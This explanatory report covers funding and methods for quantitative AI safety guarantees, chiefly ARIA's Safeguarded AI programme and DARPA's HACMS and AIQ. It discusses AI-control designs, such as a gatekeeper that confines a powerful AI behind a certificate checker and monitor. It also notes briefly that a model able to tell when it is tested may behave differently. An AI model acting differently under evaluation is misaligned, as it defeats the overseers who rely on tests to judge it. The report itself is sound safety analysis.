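# Research on quantitative AI safety guarantees: who funds it and why it attracts little money

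## What a quantitative safety guarantee is and which research counts

A quantitative safety guarantee is a justified upper bound on the probability or size of a specified harm, under stated assumptions. Engineers have long worked to such bounds. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the one they quote most often limits civil airliners to fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, not counting software faults. Some researchers want comparable numbers for artificial intelligence. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set out to develop guarantees for AI like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Government agencies, charitable foundations and a few companies fund work towards that goal, and some people in the field think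 they pay too little. Whether that is right depends on which research counts and what "too little" means.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee can take this form:

P(H during T | M, S) ≤ ε

A quantitative safety guarantee is an upper bound, ε, on the probability that harm H occurs over period T, given a world model M and a safety specification S. The world model describes mathematically the environment in which the AI acts. The safety specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable, and H is any outcome that S rules out. For an AI system that balances supply and demand on a power grid, S might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. M would contain the equations for the grid, with probabilities for swings in demand and broken lines. T might be a year, and ε one in ten thousand.

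The period matters because small risks add up. If each use of a system carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of harm, the chance of getting through a million uses without harm is about 37%. The baseline can matter too, since power grids sometimes fail with no AI involved. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan of ARIA's programme on the subject, therefore allows for specifications that cap the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

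*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) gives the best-known account of how to produce such a bound. It proposes a framework for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. A guarantee can cover a set of rival world models, which helps when experts disagree about how the environment works.

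Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each part on a scale. For world models, the scale runs from no explicit model to safety in every possible world. For specifications, it runs from none to a complete account of everything people might want. Practical proposals fall between these extremes, so the guarantees that two projects offer can differ greatly in strength.

### What testing can show

The obvious alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures. If the trials are independent and the system fails each one with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure probability that is still plausible after n trials without a failure, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n unless n is small. Drug-safety specialists call this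 the rule of three. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises that to about 4.7 million. The table shows how slowly the bound falls. Its figures come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which calculates bounds for two published sets of 520 and 2,100 test prompts.

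| Trials, none of them a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 520 | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| about 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

The set of 520 is AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Kaur calculates that a model that answers harmfully once in every thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without giving a harmful answer.

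Testing works well for common failures. Kaur notes that if a harm occurs about once in a hundred prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%. Seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit are that large. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying controllers that learn by trial and error, needs only about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

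The trouble comes with rare, severe harms. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Littlewood and Strigini reached a bleaker result for aircraft software. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some number of hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for as many hours again without failing. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years.

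Prior evidence can shorten the testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins. Strigini (2025) likewise argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that how far safe driving can raise confidence in a car depends heavily on the confidence one could justify beforehand.

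All these figures also assume that trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use, and tests of AI systems often meet neither assumption. Test writers tend to produce families of prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest. Under the standard correction, given by Kaur, a test set made up of families of 25 prompts, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carries only about 29% of the information its size suggests. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones. A mismatch with the conditions of use is worse, because harm may be concentrated in inputs that the testers never tried. A test with no harmful results then puts no limit on the rate of harm in use, unless there is some other reason to think the test inputs resemble those in use. A model that can tell when it is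 being tested may also behave differently in use.

Sharper tests can avoid some of this difficulty. Kaur considers a team of skilled attackers who would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign by this team is as much evidence of safety as a clean run on about 4,400 ordinary prompts, assuming the unsafe model errs on one in a thousand. But the percentages are illustrative, and developers rarely publish the measurements needed to replace them with real ones.

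### What a proof adds and what it still assumes

A proof covers every case that the model allows, rather than a sample of them. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does it. Formal verification is the use of these techniques to prove, usually with computer checking, that a system meets its specification. A proof about a program can cover all its possible inputs, including ones no tester would think of. Where the environment involves chance, the proof gives a bound on a probability without requiring millions of trials.

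A direct proof may not be feasible for a system that contains a neural network. Ammann describes an indirect method that uses certificates. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity something like energy that falls as the system runs. If it can never rise to the level that marks the edge of the safe region, a system that starts inside that region stays there. Finding a suitable function by hand may be impractical for a complicated system, but a second neural network can learn a candidate, which is much easier to check than to find.

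AI has made formal verification more attractive because of the same gap in difficulty between finding a proof and checking it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model's mistakes in a proof do little damage, because a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects the invalid ones.

People still have to trust everything the proof takes as given. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", so the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. Littlewood and Strigini had already separated two worries. The first was that proofs contain errors, which they expected better techniques to reduce, and automatic checkers have. The second, which they thought more fundamental, was that a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings,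 which may not match reality. Ammann accepts a version of this second worry, writing that as proof scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully.

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and let δ be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that bears on the harm. The overall probability of harm is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a billion but experts are only 99% sure of the model, the overall bound is about one in a hundred. Lowering it requires better evidence about the model rather than a better proof. The main technical objection to the whole approach is that nobody may be able to write adequate world models and specifications for general-purpose AI. Some researchers try to include part of δ in the bound. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable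 embodied AI systems* (2025), which deals with AI that acts in the physical world, starts from a risk estimated from data and adds explicit terms for error, including error from modelling the environment inaccurately.

Formal proof can now give strong assurance for some small, well-understood problems. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought it might one day give "practically complete" assurance for such problems, but said it could not yet do so for any. Since then, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, have withstood sustained attack by expert testers in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The tests were on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, judged that existing methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the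 most capable general AI models.

### Three kinds of research

seL4 is software that people wrote, and a proof about it is not a proof about an AI. Yet both sorts of proof appear under the heading of guaranteed safety, along with theoretical work that may contain no numerical bound at all. It helps to give them separate names.

System guarantees bound the behaviour of an AI system itself. An example would be a proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. These guarantees are the closest match to what most people would understand by "guaranteed safe AI". They are also the hardest to give without a world model, because the harm happens in the environment.

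Artefact guarantees are proofs about software, hardware or designs, including those that AI produces. Examples include proofs that AI-written code meets its specification and the correctness proof for the seL4 microkernel. Their link to AI risk is indirect. Verified software gives human and AI attackers fewer flaws to exploit, and verified containment could limit what a misbehaving AI can reach, but neither bounds what the AI will try to do.

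Alignment theory is mathematical research meant to justify confidence, before anyone trains or uses a powerful AI, that it will do what people intend. One example that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and a machine as partners in a game. Both score according to the person's preferences, which only the person knows, so a machine that plays well has reason to learn them by watching the person. The mathematics is exact, but it usually produces a theorem about idealised agents, which is far from an ε for any existing machine.

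Guarantee research in the broadest sense includes system guarantees, artefact guarantees and alignment theory, and every funding total depends on which of these are counted. A strict reader of the definition might count only system guarantees, which would give a small total. Adding artefact guarantees brings in money for software security, some of it from funders who were concerned about hackers, not AI. Adding alignment theory brings in grants to mathematicians and philosophers whose work may not involve proof checkers.

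Money within a single programme can move from one category to another. ARIA backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million and earmarked £18 million of that for machine-learning work on AI systems with verifiable guarantees. It later cancelled that strand, and Ammann records that the £18 million went to tools for producing formally verified artefacts. The change removed £18 million of planned funding from the total for system guarantees but left the total for all guarantee research the same.

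### Two meanings of "underfunded"

People who call this research underfunded may be making either of two claims. The first is that it receives a small share of spending on AI, on AI safety or on research generally. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2024 call for applications for ARIA funding, made this kind of claim when it said that "very little R&D effort" had gone into quantitative approaches. Checking such a claim requires a definition of the research, a total for its funding, and a figure to compare that total with.

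The second claim is that the next pound or dollar would do more good here than elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues need something like this claim when they argue that their agenda deserves more resources, since those resources would have to come from other uses. To judge it, one needs more than a funding total. One also has to ask what the next grant would buy, who would do the work, how likely it is to succeed, and what the same money would achieve in other work, such as better testing of models already in use.

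A field's small share of funding does not imply that more money would bring a high return. If a field received a hundredth of all AI safety money but every competent researcher who wanted a grant already had one, another million pounds would go to weaker projects or sit unspent. Grantmakers would say that such a field has little room for more funding, meaning that it could not absorb much more now without a sharp fall in the quality of the work. Conversely, a field that already receives a large share may still have excellent projects waiting for money.

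## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the UK's main commitment to research on AI safety guarantees. It began in 2024 with plans for AI systems that would run power grids or supply chains under mathematical guarantees. By December 2026 its one open call was for security software. ARIA could change the programme's focus this quickly because it gives one person unusual control over each programme's money.

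### How ARIA allocates money

An Act of Parliament created ARIA, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. ARIA's *Funding*, a list of its schemes and open calls, describes two kinds of award. Programmes cost £10 million to £100 million and pay for a portfolio of projects with a shared goal. Opportunity seeds give single teams up to £500,000 to explore ideas that might otherwise go unfunded.

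Each programme has a director, who writes a thesis, a public document that sets out what the programme will try to make possible and which technical bets it will place. ARIA expects a programme to change people's view of what is possible or valuable, to have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and to be something that would probably not happen without ARIA. The director then opens calls for proposals to carry out the thesis.

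Experts inside and outside ARIA review the proposals to inform the director, who selects the projects and justifies the choice internally. ARIA tells applicants that it judges the portfolio as a whole and expects each proposal to be stronger on some criteria than on others. A proposal that is excellent on some criteria but weak on others may therefore do better than it would with a panel that averages reviewers' scores.

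Directors can also redirect or stop work. Projects have milestones, and ARIA may continue, change or end a project depending on whether the team meets them. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* says directors need the freedom to expand successful work quickly and to stop other work. It also mentions "bold revisions" to the agency's AI programmes, and the clearest example is the revision of Safeguarded AI.

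### The 2024 plan

The programme's first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years to build and demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. One proposed use was balancing the electricity grid, which cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/23, so even a small improvement would be worth a lot.

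The gatekeeper was to work roughly as follows. Experts in a field such as electricity supply would write a world model and a safety specification, with help from AI assistants. A much more capable AI, confined to a secure computing environment, would then try to develop a controller for one specific task, along with a certificate showing that the controller met the specification in the world model. A separate program would check the certificate and reject the controller if the probability of a violation was above a set threshold. Once the controller was in use, a monitor would compare incoming data with the world model, and a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees would be ready to take over.

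Under this arrangement, people need to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the powerful AI. ARIA originally aimed for much more than a few products. According to Ammann, it hoped that successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers of this kind.

ARIA said it wanted the machine-learning strand to challenge the claim that AI with provably safe outputs could not compete economically, even if someone could specify what safety meant. It wanted the applications strand to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI would add no economic value beyond what ordinary AI offers.

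### The budget, strand by strand

ARIA divided the work into three strands and issued separate calls within them. The table gives the sums and team numbers from those calls.

| Strand | Call | Sum | Teams sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Theory, April 2024 | up to £3.5m for the first year | 10–16 | 22 projects |
| Tooling | Social and legal questions, October 2024 | £3.4m | 2–6 | 6 teams |
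| Tooling | Social impact, planned for late 2026 | £1m | not given | no call yet listed |
| Tooling | Software and interfaces, February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | contracts signed from July 2025 |
| Machine learning | Preparing proposals, April 2025 | £1m | up to 5 | "a handful" of teams |
| Machine learning | Main award, June 2025 | £18m | 1 | cancelled |
| Applications | Pilots, August 2024 | £5.4m | about 10 | 9 teams |
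| Applications | Full products, planned for 2026 | £8.2m or £8.4m | 2–4 | cancelled |

ARIA asked the theory teams to define languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and certificates, and to produce a single document about as long as a dissertation. Many of the projects use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, because a model of a system such as a power grid has to combine parts that different specialists describe in different ways.

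Other theory projects are about the certificates. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads one on supermartingale certificates, which can prove an upper bound on a probability. A supermartingale is a quantity that may go up or down at random but does not rise on average. If such a quantity is never negative, starts at 0.001, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, then the system's probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001, which is the guarantee's ε. Someone still has to find a suitable quantity and show that it has these properties under the world model.

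Six teams study social and legal questions that a proof cannot settle, such as who should decide how much risk is acceptable. One project, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, examines how to combine different people's safety preferences. Another, led by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, examines AI that follows the law.

The sums in the table total £54.7 million or £54.9 million, depending on which of two figures for the second applications phase is used; ARIA gave both in the same document. That leaves a little over £4 million of the £59 million. Some of it probably went on later years of theory, since the theory call covered only the first year. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* reports over £1 million for three theory projects, more than a quarter of the first-year budget for all 22.

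ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists seven Safeguarded AI contracts of more than a year that the agency signed between July and September 2025. They total £14.6 million, close to the £14.2 million in the software call. The largest went to three software developers: Obsidian Systems (£4.0 million), Ink & Switch (£3.2 million) and HASH (£3.0 million). The comparison is rough because the list does not assign contracts to strands and some sums include VAT.

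The same list has ten opportunity seeds in mathematics for safe AI, worth £2.9 million. ARIA records these separately from the programme, so the £59 million may not cover all its spending on guarantee research.

### The cancelled £18 million award

The machine-learning award was the largest item in the plan. ARIA wanted one organisation to run the whole strand and train several versions of an existing frontier model. One version would help experts write world models, and another would draw reliable conclusions from those models. Others would verify that a proposed action was safe and train controllers with guarantees.

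ARIA worried that people could misuse these abilities, so it set strict conditions on who could hold the grant. The winner had to be a UK-based non-profit with first-rate security and a board committed to the public interest. Companies and universities could not hold the grant, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit to do so. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. ARIA warned from the start that it might not select any applicant.

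The main competition opened in June 2025 with a deadline of 1 October. Dalrymple explained the programme's subsequent pivot in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He said that every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and that results on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. He said he was responding to a trend over four or five models, not to one surprising release.

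Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that they would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so late in the competition, but quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the idea on a call. If the advertised deadline still stood, they made the decision by the end of September, about two months before the interview appeared.

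Dalrymple's doubts were mainly about the planned work rather than the applicants, some of whom may not even have submitted their proposals. He now expected many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund to "come online soon by default", as frontier labs improved their models for other reasons. This meant a specialist team might spend two years building something that anyone could soon pay to use.

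That argument is strong for writing code and proofs, which the companies have commercial reasons to improve. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use to check proofs. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it did not test whether models could describe a power grid accurately enough for a proof about it to be useful, or whether they could train a controller and certify it. Frontier labs have less reason to work on those problems, so the case for leaving them to the labs is weaker.

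The cancellation also ended ARIA's plan to create a well-governed non-profit, independent of the frontier labs, to develop these abilities. If the labs supply them instead, the labs decide how to release them. The non-profit was also due to take over maintenance of the tooling strand's software in 2027. In the current plan, Ammann says ARIA still has to decide who will maintain the software once the programme ends.

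### The second thesis

In early 2026 ARIA announced that it would not run the second phase of the applications strand, in which two to four teams were to turn their pilots into working products. Teams could finish their pilots, and a few that had made exceptional progress might get extensions.

The reason was again the speed of AI progress, but the argument was different. The products were supposed to show that companies could offer powerful AI through gatekeepers instead of general chat services. This assumed that companies might hold back the most dangerous general-purpose systems, which ARIA concluded had turned out to be wrong. With powerful AI already widely available, a safer way of offering it would do less to reduce the danger.

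Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, became director. No tooling contract changed when she took over. In her thesis of May 2026, she recorded the move of the £18 million to tooling. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to AI.

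The software was originally meant for people modelling physical systems with the help of AI assistants. Ammann now wants a system in which large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs in parallel, perhaps on a scale several orders of magnitude beyond anything done so far. The agents would share something like a database that accepts a new theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, leaving people to audit the specifications and assumptions. Ammann still wants the tools to handle neural networks, chance and continuous physical processes, so the mathematics needed for system guarantees remains part of the programme.

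The programme's work on applications now starts with cybersecurity. In 2024, ARIA deliberately excluded verified software. It agreed that the approach suited such software very well, but its programmes are meant to change people's minds, and it thought the AI community already saw verified software as possible and valuable.

Ammann argues for including it now because, if AI can do most of the proving, engineers could verify systems too large for anyone to have attempted before, just as AI is making attacks cheaper. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years. Dalrymple had also argued in the November interview that results come faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure, and he thought there was less time to make a difference.

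The argument about scale is a fairly good answer to the original objection, but it is less clear that this work needs ARIA. Dalrymple expects frontier labs to be eager to train their models with the programme's tools and examples, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. If so, the labs have their own reasons to get better at verification, and his argument against the £18 million award could also be made against paying for this work. The best reply is that labs will improve the general skill, but somebody still has to choose the software that matters most, specify what it must do and get people to use it, which is what the new call is for.

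### The cybersecurity call

The call opened on 20 May 2026 with a budget of £20 million. ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software and prove that it has the properties that matter. One independent "red team" would receive £2–3 million to attack everything the blue teams made. Six blue teams and a red team at the top of those ranges would cost £24 million, which is more than the budget.

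Work proceeds in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and verifying it against a specification and a list of attacks it must resist. A red team, which can watch the work throughout, then attacks the component for a week and writes a report. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA. The short cycle lets ARIA raise its ambitions as AI models improve. About eight sprints fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027. ARIA expects teams of two to four people and computing costs averaging up to £200,000 a sprint. Over eight sprints, computing could take about half of a £3 million award.

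ARIA's suggested targets include the software behind SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The team would have to prove that no sequence of bytes sent by an attacker without an account could let the attacker in or make the program misbehave. If the proof is correct, the specification is complete, and everything beneath the verified code works as assumed, the probability of that harm is zero. Someone could still log in with a stolen password.

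The red team is meant to test those conditions, since a real attacker may use a route that the blue team did not consider. Ammann excludes from the call attacks that rely on tricking people, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers' software, or physical methods such as measuring a chip's power use. She estimates that the remaining attacks, carried out purely by sending data to a computer, account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

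ARIA intended to notify the first winners by 31 July 2026 and start their projects on 1 September. By early December it had not named any winners but said it would in the coming months. Blue teams can still apply. ARIA reviews applications every quarter, expects to fund only a small number, and may fund none in a given round. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so a team that starts in January would have time for about five sprints.

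The amount of money left for them is unclear. ARIA still lists the call at £20 million, but its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), a mid-year forecast, lists £10 million for a rolling call shared between Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, a programme on secure dealings between AI agents.

### What the funded teams have produced

The best-documented project concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by HASH, a start-up, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library of mathematical models of those chains, and identified the most promising uses for AI with guarantees. It is now building and testing tools with industrial partners. This fits ARIA's brief for the pilots, which was to find out what customers needed and to prepare test problems. ARIA does not yet mention any bound from the project on the probability of a harm.

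The other pilots were at a similar stage by design. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams, two led from Oxford, working on ways to give guarantees in safety-critical settings.

Ammann's reading list includes a theoretical paper from April 2026 by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project. The paper is about how to combine Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system. This could matter in practice, because nobody is likely to find a single certificate for an entire power grid. The paper is a step towards system guarantees, but still some distance from a guarantee for any particular system.

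### Where the £59 million now goes

The published figures show a large shift away from system guarantees, but they do not add up exactly. The table groups them by the purpose of each funding call. It counts tooling separately because the same tools can be used for proofs about neural networks or ordinary software.

| Purpose | Plan in mid-2025 | After May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System guarantees only | £32.8m | £6.4m |
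| Artefact guarantees only | none | £20m |
| Tooling for either | £22.1m | £40.1m |
| Total | £54.9m | £66.5m |

The new total is £7.5 million more than the £59 million figure that ARIA still gives for the programme. Calls do not always use their full budgets, part of the £18 million moved to tooling may be paying for cybersecurity, and ARIA may have added money. The second column shows what ARIA has offered, which may be more than it will spend.

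On these figures, the share of the £59 million for work aimed only at system guarantees has fallen from more than half to about a ninth. About a third is now for artefact guarantees alone. Most of the rest is for tooling, which can support either kind of guarantee depending on how people use it. Its main users over the next year will probably be the cybersecurity teams, so in practice it favours artefact guarantees. A little of the money fits neither category, such as the funding for Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety, which is alignment theory.

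One large contract could change these figures. In April 2026 ARIA added £5.7 million and 18 months to a contract with HASH, bringing it to £6.5 million. The contract must originally have been worth about £0.8 million, so it cannot be the £3.0 million one that HASH signed in July 2025. That original value is about right for an applications pilot, and ARIA had said it might extend the best pilots. If the money is for the medicines project, spending aimed only at system guarantees is closer to £12 million, or a fifth of the programme. But HASH also builds tools for ARIA, and the disclosure does not name the project.

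Other funding extensions that spring were consistent with the expansion of tooling. Ink & Switch received another £1.7 million on its existing Safeguarded AI contract. ARIA can also quickly expand work it likes. For example, it raised a £177,006 seed grant to Galois, a formal methods company, to £3.4 million, nearly seven times the usual limit for a seed grant.

### What one director's discretion gains and costs

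The main gain is speed. ARIA stopped the £18 million competition after two conversations and put the money into something its director valued more. Many funders would have felt bound to finish the competition, and might have spent two years paying for work they no longer thought worthwhile. ARIA also published a frank account of its reasons, so outsiders can judge them.

The director's discretion may also have made the programme possible. The director had spent years developing the idea and did not need persuading, but a panel of established researchers might have hesitated to commit £59 million to it while it was unproven.

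Applicants bore some of the losses. Teams that had received no money to prepare could enter the main machine-learning competition, but they too had to design an organisation and find outside backers. Teams running pilots had expected to compete for a second phase, which ARIA then dropped. ARIA honoured its existing contracts, but people who give up other work to enter a field need some confidence that the next stage of funding will exist, and two cancellations within about six months have given them less reason for it.

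The change also depended heavily on one person's forecast. Dalrymple's superiors agreed to it, but the interview mentions no outside review of the decision to cancel. ARIA does use outside experts to assess proposals. The forecast may well be right about the abilities of frontier models, but it is less certain whether those models will be reliable enough to help with this work. Ammann says the programme is still watching how well alignment methods work as AI improves. If they work poorly, the programme will have little time to respond. Tooling was fully funded by May 2026, and although Ammann has left open the possibility of another applications call in 2027, the programme ends that year.

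## United States defence and science agencies

US agencies were funding guarantee research well before ARIA existed. The main programmes belong to the military's DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, mostly at universities.

The armed forces have a stronger reason than most customers to want guarantees, because they operate the systems they buy and bear the losses when those systems fail. Their enemies also look for failures. A flaw that appears on one random input in a billion will rarely affect an ordinary user, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), hostile states have trained skilled hackers and have shown that they can steal the source code of sensitive military systems, so keeping a design secret offers little protection.

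The military often wants to prevent a hijacked drone or a failed mission, whereas many AI safety researchers worry about losing control of a powerful AI. But the techniques overlap, and DARPA has tested some of them more severely than anyone else.

### HACMS: proofs tested by attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether formal methods could protect real vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the assumed attackers, who had no physical access to the vehicles but knew everything about them, including the design and all the source code. DARPA left out physical attacks because they are harder to carry out on many vehicles at once, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

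The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. Everyone in the programme could study and change one vehicle in each pair, but only people with links to the manufacturer could work on the other. For aircraft, the open vehicle was a hobbyist's quadcopter and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

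A red team of professional hackers first attacked the unmodified vehicles for six weeks and found serious flaws in all of them. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. It also broke into the helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by some of the engineers who later secured the helicopter, says the red team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

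The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software in about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the software is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or write memory it should not. They also proved that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that the motor controller will eventually act on any valid message that reaches the quadcopter. The red team spent six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

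Formal methods could not cover all the software on the helicopter, so the engineers divided its mission computer into compartments isolated by the seL4 microkernel. They put the camera software, which was unverified code running on Linux, in one compartment. The code that checks commands from the ground and passes them to the flight computer was kept separate from it. Proofs about seL4 show that, if it is set up correctly, a program in one compartment cannot read or change another's data without permission. An attacker who takes over the camera software can therefore send out false camera data but cannot fly the helicopter.

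DARPA tested this by giving the red team full control of the camera compartment, but the team could not break out of it. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission in Arizona, with a pilot on board in case of trouble, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the test pilots noticed no difference from the ordinary version.

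DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment. The engineers, more cautiously, say that their tools did not yet give an overall proof of the system's security, and that they argued only informally for the last step, from the kernel's proved properties to the security of the whole aircraft. Their proofs also exclude timing channels, in which a program leaks information through how long its operations take. According to a 2025 paper on drone security, *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, HACMS also did not consider commands that look harmless but make the vehicle fail.

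DARPA's HACMS programme produced artefact guarantees, but DARPA's accounts of it give no total cost. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* put one part of HACMS, the joint project that included Boeing and the seL4 developers, at US$18 million over four and a half years.

According to Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Congress directed the Defense Department to study the programme's methods. DARPA has since funded follow-on work on older code, certification and parsers, the routines that read incoming data. It links parsers to roughly 80% of publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities. Another programme, PROVERS, is developing tools to help ordinary engineers both write software that is easy to prove correct and repair the proofs when the code changes.

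By 2025 DARPA was arguing that its tools could secure nearly all existing and future military systems. It listed the remaining obstacles as the expertise required, a steep learning curve, unpolished tools and high initial costs. If DARPA is right, the main problem for this kind of software is low adoption of the tools, and another research programme would help only so far as it made them easier to use.

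### AI Quantified

DARPA opened AI Quantified (AIQ) in June 2024 to look for mathematical guarantees about when a generative model will or will not show a capability. Engineers could write down what the helicopter's software was supposed to do, but they cannot do so for most of what a language model does, and they often cannot predict which tasks the model will manage.

The programme is based on a criticism of AI testing. DARPA's *AIQ* compares current evaluations to quizzes for people, and says there is no reason to believe that a model would give the same answers if someone reworded the questions. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), adds that poor scoring can make abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-step task only when every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time passes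 about 11% of such tests, and at 95% it passes about 60%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a jump in the score.

DARPA split the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first, led by people such as mathematicians, computer scientists and statisticians, develop theories that predict how a model will perform. Teams in the second test those predictions at scale. DARPA barred organisations from working in both areas, so none tests its own theories.

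The theories address three levels of problem. At the level of specific problems, a team uses results on some questions to predict results on similar ones. One tool that DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how quickly a function can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here f could be a model's score on a question, d the distance between two questions on some scale, and L a constant. If L is 2 and a model scores 0.90 on one question, it must score at least 0.86 on a question 0.02 away. The guarantee covers untested questions, but it is useful only if someone can prove that L is small and find a measure of distance that makes sense for language.

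At the level of classes of problems, the teams try to identify the underlying skills that a group of tasks requires, so that they can predict how a model will do on new combinations. At the third level, natural classes, a team starts with a type of problem and predicts which model or architecture will handle it best, ideally before anyone has trained the model. DARPA's example is whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

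For specific problems, DARPA's AIQ programme wants predictions within 5% of the measured result. That accuracy would be very useful to a commander choosing between models, but it is too coarse for rare, severe harms. A theory that predicted a 99.9% success rate for a model that succeeded 96% of the time would meet the target, even though the model failed 40 times as often as predicted. AIQ also provides only part of a system's safety guarantee, because it bounds performance and someone must still specify which failures are harmful.

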